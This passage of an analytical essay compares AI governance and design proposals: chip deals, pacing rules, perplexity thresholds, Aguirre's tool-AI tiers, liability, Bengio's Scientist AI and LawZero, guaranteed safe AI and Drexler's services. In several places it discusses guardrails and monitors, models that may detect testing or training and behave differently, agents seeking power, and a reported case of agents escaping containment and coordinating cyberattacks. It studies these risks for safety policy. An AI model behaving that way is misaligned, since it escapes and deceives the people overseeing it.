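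The deal therefore depends on the threat to destroy chips. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The violator might also have disabled the codes or sent troops to guard its data centres. Davidson's main doubt, though, is whether the other side would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation, but enforcing this deal would require a country to attack despite that expectation. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed American ones, and would be tempted to do nothing.

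The damage would be enormous, because the attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Otherwise the violator could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might carry out the attack automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let AI commit an act of war while governments were still arguing about whether to trust it.

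Kokotajlo accepts that a government might decide not to press the button, but replies that it would decline only if it thought the risk was fairly low. This reply is weak, because governments can be wrong about risk, and Kokotajlo himself names mistaken regulators as his chief concern. He also makes a good point, which is that the world would still have gained several years of slower and more open research. What people know about alignment when an intelligence explosion starts may matter more than how long it lasts.

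Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and make slow progress through better algorithms. If that deal collapsed, companies would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this variant very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he prefers his own version because adding chips can be reversed and algorithmic progress cannot. However, reversing it requires somebody willing to destroy the chips. Co-author Thomas Larsen concludes that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious concern and both verification and the destruction of chips are reliable, according to *Executive summary*.

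Nobody knows yet whether those conditions hold, which favours Davidson's view about what to do first. Governments that start with a freeze on chips can add more later, but those that start by building would have to scrap hugely valuable property to change course. He is not sure which approach is safer, and he supports the basic idea of Plan A. His objection matters more if the present course is less dangerous. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up changes little. But if the risk is 10 per cent because a shortage of chips would keep progress gradual, building 10,000 times more computing power could make matters much worse.

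He also worries about who would win a renewed race. Under Plan A, the American share of computing power falls from 80 per cent to 35 per cent by 2040, China's share rises from 8 per cent to 20 per cent, and Chinese companies can read American algorithms for free. These terms make China more likely to sign, but they also give the United States a reason to refuse.

### What the companies propose

Companies and the White House also took up the question of pace in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, followed in September by Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and a White House accord. Amodei later suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between models, which would limit a company to at most four to six generations a year. A developer that needs nine months for each generation would lose at most a quarter of its speed. If AI systems cut those nine months to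 one, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation from one month to four. The rule would restrain companies most when self-improvement was fastest, although they could keep working with older models during the wait.

Amodei and Kokotajlo would both recognise OpenAI's principle that companies may pass a capability threshold only with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's other principle goes further. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. The company reasons that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

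The company draws on its own experience to argue for common standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other companies were being equally careful. It has since published its progress on perplexity over time, hoping that others will adopt the measure.

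A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity threshold would cover gains that a company made by using a better algorithm on the same chips. Developers can also predict perplexity before training more accurately than they can predict most particular abilities.

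Comparing companies would be harder, because the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 2, while one that divides it into 500 has a perplexity of 4, although they predict the text equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring the score per character. They would also need to keep the test passages secret, since a model that had seen them in training would look more capable than it was, and a company close to a threshold might be tempted to make its model look worse.

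The more serious gap is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while much of the danger comes from what a model does. Companies turn a model into a better agent by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer, or rewarding it for finishing tasks, and this doesn't necessarily improve its prediction of ordinary text. Because perplexity is an average, it can also hide a dangerous speciality. If one token in 10,000 concerned weapons design, and the probability a model gave to the correct token in those cases rose from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, its perplexity would fall by less than 0.05 per cent. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model is honest. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it, and would have to rely mostly on those to detect dangerous abilities.

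Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people. Language models already predict the next word of ordinary text better than humans do, but people are still better at many other things. A regulator enforcing OpenAI's limit would need a separate method for converting perplexity into a measure of the gap between human and machine intelligence.

### Speed or direction

Amodei's waiting period affects only speed. A company would build the same successor by the same methods a few months later.

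OpenAI's limits would mostly do the same. The industry already uses perplexity as one of its measures of progress, so a threshold sets how far companies may go along the current path. The requirement to show that people can monitor a model could change the path itself. According to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and a firm requirement could push companies away from efficient but unreadable designs. Companies would then have to make models that people can monitor as well as models that score well on perplexity. If the requirement kept ruling out the most profitable designs, engineers would eventually be working on a different technology.

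Plan A would change more, while keeping superintelligence as the goal. It would favour large models with readable reasoning over new kinds of AI, at least until the late 2030s. Kokotajlo also wishes that AI companies would automate other people's jobs before their own, and he has suggested requiring them to devote 80 per cent of their computing power to customers and 20 per cent to research. The rule would move resources from building models to using them, but it would not create another line of research. In Alexander's best case, researchers eventually replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove things about. That would be a real change of direction, but Plan A relies on the expert-level AI systems of the 2030s to discover it, and companies would first have to build those systems with roughly the present methods.

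## The case for building tools and forbidding autonomous general systems

Plan A would let companies build AI as capable as the best human experts and then use it to work out how to control its successors. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to build tools instead of such systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) asks governments to prevent AGI as well as superintelligence, and describes what engineers would work on in the meantime in more detail than MIRI does.

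### From tool AI to three properties

The idea predates the worry about superintelligence. In 1960, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the idea into the debate about AI risk in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He distinguished a tool, which works out a good course of action and displays it, from an agent, which carries it out. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but leaves the driving to the user.

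Karnofsky thought that MIRI had neglected the distinction between tools and agents. Yudkowsky replied that a tool could also be dangerous if its plans were too complicated for people to check. To warn users about a plan's side effects, the program would first need a model of which side effects they cared about.

Karnofsky's tool lacks autonomy. Aguirre's definition is wider, because a tool may lack any one of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). It therefore allows useful machines that have to act alone. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action, and that it must avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. Aguirre would accept such a taxi because it can do little except drive.

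Aguirre objects to combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one AI system because such a system could replace people outright. A system without autonomy needs someone to decide what it should do, one without generality needs people for everything outside its speciality, and one without much intelligence loses to human experts. He expects that companies and governments would hand over more and more decisions to systems with all three, until the systems held the power that their owners had hoped to gain.

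This argument is stronger about replacement than about catastrophe, because a general, expert-level model with no autonomy could still help someone design a weapon. Aguirre accepts that systems with two of the properties are riskier than those with one, and would allow them under stricter supervision. His ban on the full combination is not necessarily permanent, since he would let humanity as a whole decide to build more powerful systems once it had the science and institutions to do so safely.

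### Classifying real systems

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) contains a test based on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. Autonomy is high if the system can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Generality is high if it has a wide range of uses, can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is high if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

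| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Number high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | 1 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | Low | High | High | 2 |
| Driverless car | High | Low | Arguable | 1 or 2 |

AlphaFold is easy to classify, but driverless cars are harder. The institute lists them as autonomous and not general, yet by its own definition a car that drives as well as an expert is also highly intelligent, so it would face the same rules as o3, which can answer doctoral-level questions in several sciences. The institute also counts MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and video games, as both general and intelligent, although its developers trained it separately for each game.

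The classification of o3 is harder to defend. OpenAI used a version of the model in Deep research, a feature that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report without further instructions. That seems to involve many steps and little oversight, so o3 might have two properties in a chat window and three in Deep research. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper suggests that an independent body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves, which makes more sense than measuring a model's autonomy in isolation.

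The required level of performance also matters. The institute requires expert-level performance, whereas *Keep the Future Human* defines full AGI as matching or exceeding top human capability on all three properties. OpenAI's research agents might already count as AGI by the lower standard. A government that adopted that standard could have to withdraw existing products, while the higher standard might affect only future ones.

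### Tiered safety standards

The institute assigns each system to a risk tier.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the properties high | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One high | No requirement | Safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Two high | Registration | Approval of a numerical estimate showing that the risk of major harm is low enough |
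| 3 | All three high | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Banned | Banned |

Only Tier 4 is an outright ban, which would last until countries agreed to lift it. For Tier 3, a company would have to prove, among other things, that its system would never resist being turned off. Nobody can yet prove that about a large neural network, so for now the rule would in effect forbid AGI as well.

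Tier 2 would cover much of what the leading companies sell. The institute compares its numerical estimates with those for nuclear power, where it says American regulators require an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. Reactor engineers can build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no such figures for the parts of a neural network and would have to rely largely on testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that

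failure rate < 3 ÷ n, approximately.

To show that a chatbot causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million conversations, a company would need about three million trials that resembled real use and caused no serious harm. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day might still cause serious harm a thousand times daily. Ruling out rarer failures takes more trials, and no number of trials is enough if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

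The tiers also have a timing problem. Companies must register a Tier 2 system or get approval for a Tier 3 plan before training, when the model's abilities are still uncertain. Models often gain autonomy only after training. If another firm connects a registered Tier 2 model to tools and lets it work alone, the resulting system may belong in Tier 3 even though regulators never approved a plan before it was trained. Regulators could require approval for the new product, but they would first have to learn that it existed.

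### Counting and capping computation

Computation is easier to regulate because a developer can calculate beforehand how much a model will need. Aguirre first proposes a standard way to count and report the computation companies use to train and run large models, with technical checks on the totals. He then proposes hard caps on that computation, written into law and built into AI chips.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Chips have the advantage that manufacturers can build controls into them. Many phones already use cryptography to tie hardware to software, so they run only approved operating systems and become useless to a thief. AI chips could similarly verify their location, or block connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit cluster size.

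A regulator could also meter AI chips with codes that each permit a set number of operations, like those in Plan A. If a code covered 10²⁰ operations, an H100 running at half its top speed would need a new one about every 28 hours. Withholding the codes would be an off switch like the one MIRI wants, and whoever issued them would have enormous power over AI companies and their customers. Manufacturers would have to build the controls into new chips, and inspectors would have to track the old ones.

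The institute's cap on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in just under four months, and one ten times larger in 12 days. A cap this high would let companies train large general models, so much of the restriction on models below it would have to come from the rules for Tiers 2 and 3.

The cap on running a system is meant to stop AI from operating too fast for people to supervise. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could produce 500 million tokens a second. The cap's effect would depend largely on how regulators counted copies. A company could run thousands of copies side by side if each had its own allowance, while a popular chatbot might exceed a shared allowance just by having a lot of customers.

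Better methods would also weaken a fixed cap. Suppose, for example, that they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model trained at the cap five years from now would then match one that needs 32 times as much computation today. The institute's standards mention an agreement to lift the cap but not one to lower it. Aguirre would leave more research legal than MIRI would, and relies on the tiers and liability to steer it.

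### Making tools the cheaper choice

Aguirre wants companies to face strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. They would have to pay for the harm these systems cause however careful they had been, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the victim must show that the company was careless. More limited and controllable systems would get safe harbours, which are exemptions from strict liability.

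Britain's Automated Vehicles Act offers a precedent. As the European think tank interface explains, the act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. The think tank favours a similar shift for AI agents. It also points out that agents are so unpredictable that victims would struggle to show a company could have prevented the harm, which is a good reason not to rely on negligence.

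A company's expected bill for accidents is

expected cost = chance of an accident × damage × chance of having to pay.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year, while a tool for the same job would earn $80 million because it needs more human staff. Each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $5 billion of damage, and victims can prove carelessness one time in ten. Under a negligence rule, the company would expect to pay $5 million a year in damages for either product, so it would build the agent. If it were strictly liable for the agent alone, it would expect to pay $50 million a year for the agent's damage. It would make $50 million from the agent or $75 million from the tool, so it would build the tool. An insurer would charge for this risk every year, so the company would notice the difference before any accident.

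The tool in this example is no safer than the agent. Its only advantage is that the law puts it in a different category, so badly drawn categories could push companies towards the wrong product. Lawmakers would do better to make the exemption depend on evidence that people can control the system.

Liability also works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of $1 trillion in damage costs society an average of $100 million a year, but a company with $10 billion in assets can expect to lose only $1 million a year. If the disaster ended civilisation, nobody could sue the company. Aguirre notes that AI companies hope to capture a significant share of a world economy worth $100 trillion a year, and some would accept a very large legal risk for that. Liability can influence everyday choices between agents and tools, but governments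 would need the caps and licences to prevent a reckless attempt at superintelligence.

### What companies would build

Engineers would still have many systems to build if autonomous general ones were forbidden. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, recommends narrow systems for jobs such as scientific modelling and speech recognition, general systems at human level or below, and "oracles" that answer questions without acting on the answers. Aguirre expects companies to spend their money on making smaller models better, more varied and more specialised once the race for size is over.

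He also recommends composite systems, which combine several AI models and ordinary programs in a way people can follow. A hospital might use one model to read scans, another to search medical journals, and a conventional program to check for dangerous drug combinations, and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Some of the parts might be impossible to understand from the inside, but none would be close to AGI. The staff could inspect what each part passed to the next and replace any that kept making mistakes.

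The whole system could be both general and highly capable, so its status as a tool would depend on the doctor. She would be in control if she had time to look at the scan and disagree, but would have little control if she had to approve hundreds of treatments an hour. Aguirre therefore asks for people to be closely involved in the important decisions. Where a system does act alone, he wants a limit on what it can do and a justified estimate of the chance that the limit fails. Companies would also be tempted to save money by removing the doctor, which could turn a tool into an agent without anyone training a new model.

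Aguirre explains more fully than MIRI who would pay. He proposes an American "Apollo project" for controllable AI, which would fund secure chips, software that engineers can prove safe from attack, and scientific research using AI. Public bodies and nonprofits could develop models alongside private companies. Governments could tax AI companies, invest part of the money in those companies' shares and pay the public a dividend. Aguirre doesn't estimate the cost of any of this, and much of it would be worth doing whether or not governments banned AGI.

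Tools would also cause problems. He expects them to displace a great many workers over a period of years, though fewer than AGI would, and thinks governments would probably need to provide some form of basic income or assets. Scammers could use them to impersonate people, and advertisers could use them to manipulate customers. He would also restrict the release of powerful models' weights, even though this leaves more control with a few companies. Cures for disease would take longer to arrive than with a safe AGI, although he thinks people would lose surprisingly little overall.

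Aguirre concludes that these risks are probably manageable as long as tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Companies have since released considerably stronger models. Astra's skill at finding software flaws would be dangerous even in a tool that waited for a person's instructions. The three-property test would not by itself keep the risks manageable, so regulators would have to use the Tier 2 rules to hold back some tools solely because they were too capable.

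The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes such a world in a scenario set in 2035, where people hold back from AGI and rely on tools for scientific progress. A scenario like this helps readers judge whether they would want to live in that world, but its writers can assume the political agreement that real governments would have to negotiate.

### The declaration and the later essays

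Many people unfamiliar with the technical details of AI support the general aim. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and appeared in March. It groups its principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and responsibility and accountability for AI companies. The principles include an off switch for powerful systems, tests of chatbots for harm to mental health, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophes. They would also prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

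Organisations that rarely appear on the same list have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. This breadth helps politically because a plan to redirect a large industry needs support from more than one party or profession.

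But the signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the declaration contains no thresholds, inspectors or timetable. It calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is "not obvious", but doesn't specify who would decide what is obvious. Signatories who can agree on a statement of principles might still disagree over a bill. A union might want strict limits on any tool that replaces its members, while a campaigner against superintelligence might allow the same tool.

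Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI*, launched in May 2026, tries to supply the missing mechanisms. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he criticised four races among AI companies: to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their jobs and build superintelligence. He argued against the last two in his 2025 essay. The first two involve products that may be far from AGI, such as a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking. A cap on computation would not stop such products, and a companion that only talks might even qualify as a tool under the three-property test.

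According to the launch text, which the signatory Donline (2026) reposted, the series proposes rules on responsibility that would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents, safety checks that become stricter with capability and risk, and controls on computing power that would block superintelligence, and it describes tools that could compete commercially. These proposals largely develop the 2025 measures, with more emphasis on autonomy. That emphasis is sensible now that companies sell agents widely, but the spread of agents also makes the policy more disruptive. In early 2025 lawmakers could have discouraged a product that few people used, whereas now they would be asking businesses to give up agents that already do their work.

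## The case for changing how AI systems are designed

Aguirre relies on caps, licences and liability to steer companies away from autonomous general systems. Other researchers want to change how engineers build AI. A system might be general and very capable without having goals of its own, or it might act only within limits proved safe. The main proposals are Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI, which uses mathematical proof, and Eric Drexler's plan to replace one general agent with many limited services. Companies could adopt any of these without waiting for a ban, but few will unless the resulting systems are nearly as useful as agents.

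### Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, traces the danger to the way companies train AI. They first train a model to imitate human writing, from which it could learn to lie, scheme and try to stay alive as people do. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving answers people like or completing tasks. Either step could leave the model with goals that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains the world without acting in it.

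One argument for changing how AI systems are designed is that a system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI, a proposed design, would keep the intelligence but have no goals and do nothing except estimate probabilities. It would be far more general than AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because people could ask it about any subject.

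The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose the data on a new drug leave a 70 per cent chance that it is fairly safe and would injure 1 per cent of patients, and a 30 per cent chance that it blocks an important enzyme and would injure 40 per cent. The inference machine would put a patient's risk at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.7 per cent. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report 1 per cent.

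Most text is evidence only that somebody wrote it. If a blogger claims that a drug is safe, engineers would therefore record "a blogger wrote that the drug is safe" and treat the drug's safety as a separate unknown. Users could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what a person would probably write about it.

Predictions can also change the events they concern. If a trusted AI forecast a run on a bank, customers might rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. An AI that earned rewards for accurate forecasts could learn to cause bank runs. Scientist AI's developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. A user could also ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast.

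Scientists could use the Scientist AI to suggest explanations and choose the experiments most likely to decide between them. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, it would consider the plausible meanings of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues would start by adapting existing language models to this job. That would be quicker than building the full design, but these models learned by imitating people, which the full design tries to avoid.

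The Scientist AI design might prevent AI from developing goals by accident, but people could still easily turn the predictor into an agent on purpose. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out that action, add the result to the next question, and repeat. The combined system would then have a goal, even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions. They also concede that technical measures are not enough without laws, since anyone who controlled the system could remove the second copy.

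### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In July 2026 its researchers published a mathematical argument that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reason in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, to cause serious harm, a predictor would usually have to underestimate danger in many answers that fit together.

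They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a group. The dangerous share of every group is then at most C × R, so

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound follows from C and R by simple algebra. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can compute either one in practice.

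They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which must misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users before severe harm occurs. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, all 10,000 would happen together with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration. Their theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because one flaw in a neural network can cause many errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had a flawed model of how manipulation works, it might make all 10,000 errors for that reason, and R would then be at least one in 1,000.

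The argument that C is small is more persuasive. Training on fixed data gives a predictor no reward for causing harm, so it could make dangerous predictors more common only as a side effect of favouring something else. But Bengio and colleagues have not fully ruled out a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network. The 2025 proposal suggested that a preference for simple theories would help, because 10 extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This reasoning applies to the theories the system writes down, but less clearly to the network that evaluates them.

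Researchers could test the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would mean R could not be small, but finding none would be inconclusive because the search might have missed some. Companies would also have to accept an unusual restriction on choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. For example, they could not keep whichever version their customers liked best.

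LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that contain the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents, which would compete most directly with commercial systems, so it will need a further safety argument for them.

So far LawZero has published more theory than engineering. The safety case lists requirements for separating claims from facts but includes no finished algorithm. In one experiment, LawZero researchers altered the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could easily detect the change. One alteration resembled a technique that developers use in training, so a model might be able to detect training and behave differently during it.

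LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August 2025 it had raised more than $35 million and won a Gates Foundation grant, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The Canadian government has also promised support, but LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

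This is enough for research but probably not for a system that rivals the leading companies' models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that Bengio plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund full-scale training. He considers scale essential because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Until someone trains a large Scientist AI, nobody will know whether the design sacrifices much ability for safety.

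### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that engineers prove a system is safe before they use it. They need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not. The world model can leave out details that don't matter for safety, but it should include every effect that does and, where possible, err on the side of pessimism.

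Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical tank that must never exceed 100°C. In the world model, the temperature T changes each minute according to

next T = T + u + d,

where u is the heating or cooling that the AI chooses, and d is an outside disturbance of at most one degree either way. A checker allows the AI's choice only if T + u + 1 ≤ 100. Otherwise, it cools the tank by one degree. A permitted choice cannot take the temperature above 100, even with the worst disturbance. Nor can the cooling, because the next temperature would be at most T − 1 + 1 = T. A tank that starts at or below 100°C will therefore stay there.

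The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u. The controller could be a huge neural network that nobody understands, or one that picks values of u that would overheat the tank. The engineers prove something about a simple checker instead of the network itself, which avoids a problem with the Future of Life Institute's strictest tier.

They can also allow for rare accidents. If a larger disturbance has a probability of at most ε in any minute, then over n minutes

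P(overheating) ≤ n × ε.

With ε at one in a billion, the risk over a year of 525,600 minutes is at most about one in 1,900.

However, a proof can't rule out dangers that its world model omits. If a faulty valve could heat the tank by two degrees in a minute and the engineers had left this out, the checker would allow one degree of heating at 98°C and the tank could reach 101°C, even though the mathematics was correct. Engineers can study a tank for years to find such faults, but they have no equations like the tank's for how patients will respond to medical advice or how voters will respond to a political message. More cautious assumptions help only up to a point, since a checker whose model included every possible human reaction would reject almost every action.

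LawZero's safety case has a similar weakness. It measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would calculate from the available data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the reasoner may underestimate it too.

The largest public test of guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in business and in safety-critical work. One part is building a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proof checking, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A second part was to develop the machine learning needed to use them. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed £18 million for one new team to lead that part's next phase.

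ARIA cancelled the search for that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders thought they would probably have chosen nobody, and they expected commercial AI to provide many of the necessary abilities soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, and ARIA has expanded the work on the common platform and turned towards practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that commercial software and hardware are secure. Examples range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

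Software is a sensible place to start because engineers know the rules of a programming language much better than the rules of society. Nobody has to trust a long proof written by an AI, because a small, reliable program can check every step. Success would make computers harder to attack, including by AI, but it would not show that anyone can write an adequate world model for a general assistant. The programme also now depends on companies continuing to improve the general models that some of the other proposals would restrict.

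### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether very advanced AI had to be an agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services instead. Each service would produce a particular result within a fixed budget and time, then stop. To design a bridge, for example, one service could draft plans, another could calculate the loads and a third could estimate the cost, while engineers chose between the plans. Together, the services could eventually do any task people wanted, including developing new services.

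Drexler's design would also change recursive self-improvement. Some services could propose better algorithms and others could test them, while developers decided which to adopt. AI research could speed up a great deal without any one system redesigning itself. People would therefore have chances to intervene, although a fast-moving company might not use them.

Companies trained a few general models and adapted them to many jobs, instead of training a separate model for each service as Drexler had proposed. He adjusted his proposal in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), in which general language models take on separate roles. Some propose plans and others criticise them, people choose a plan, and further models carry out its steps as limited tasks. Engineers can build this with existing models, so it needs much less new research than Scientist AI.

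In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler also argues that people expect AI to want to survive because they are thinking of animals. Evolution selected animals for survival, whereas developers select AI for doing tasks well. This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent system wants power. But Bengio worries that because survival and power help with many tasks, reinforcement learning might encourage an agent to seek them even if its developers didn't intend it to.

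A collection of limited services could still act as an agent. An online shop might use one service to forecast sales, another to set prices, a third to design the website and a fourth to report the profits back to the first. Each does a small job, but the whole system pursues profit month after month. It might start hiding the button for cancelling a subscription because this raises profits, even though nobody asked any of the services to do so.

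Drexler accepts that people could build agents out of services, but argues that they would not need to, because they could get the benefits of advanced AI while choosing the goals, approving the plans and limiting the budgets themselves. The shop's system would be much less like an agent if a manager had to approve each change to the website. Its safety would then depend on whether the manager had time to examine the changes, as it does for the doctor in Aguirre's hospital.

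Services might also work together in ways their operators did not intend. Drexler suggested that operators could prevent this by using models with different training, restricting what the models can tell one another, and rewarding them for finding each other's mistakes. If three reviewing services each missed 10 per cent of dangerous plans independently, only one dangerous plan in 1,000 would get past all three. But copies of the same model might all miss the same 10 per cent. Operators may struggle to find independent reviewers when only a few companies make the best models.

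Events in 2026 make this a practical concern. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes AI agents that escaped containment and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. These incidents are a warning that operators must test whether their systems are really separate. They do not refute Drexler's design, which would give services less freedom than these agents had.

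### What would show that these designs can compete

A fair test of Scientist AI would compare it with an ordinary model that had the same data and computing power. Both could predict the results of experiments carried out after training ended. The Scientist AI should be well calibrated, so that events to which it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. It should also be informative. A weather forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day may be well calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

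A guardrail must also avoid too many false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the guardrail catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million actions, it would stop 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, and many customers would switch it off. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless action in 10,000, about half of the actions it blocked would be harmful. Computation matters too, because a guardrail as large as the agent could roughly double it by reading everything the agent did, and add more if it had to consider several explanations for each action.

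To test guaranteed safe AI, engineers could build the same product with and without proofs, then compare the cost, the speed and the number of flaws that skilled attackers find. ARIA's eight projects could provide some of this evidence. Testing would be harder outside software, where engineers would need to record how often events differed from their world model and whether their safety margins were large enough.

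Drexler's design would be the easiest to test now. Researchers could give the same models, budget and long projects to a single agent and to a set of services under human direction. They should count the finished work, the hours people spent, and any unauthorised actions. If a project had 200 steps and each approval took five minutes, a person would need almost 17 hours to approve every step, but only 50 minutes to approve ten. The most useful result would be the smallest number of approvals that still let people catch serious mistakes.

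These designs don't have to match agents at everything. A hospital or power company might accept slower work in return for far fewer dangerous errors, and insurers might charge it less. If customers like these bought a design without a law requiring them to, that would be strong evidence that it can compete. If agents remain much cheaper or more capable, market pressure will make it hard for companies to choose anything else.

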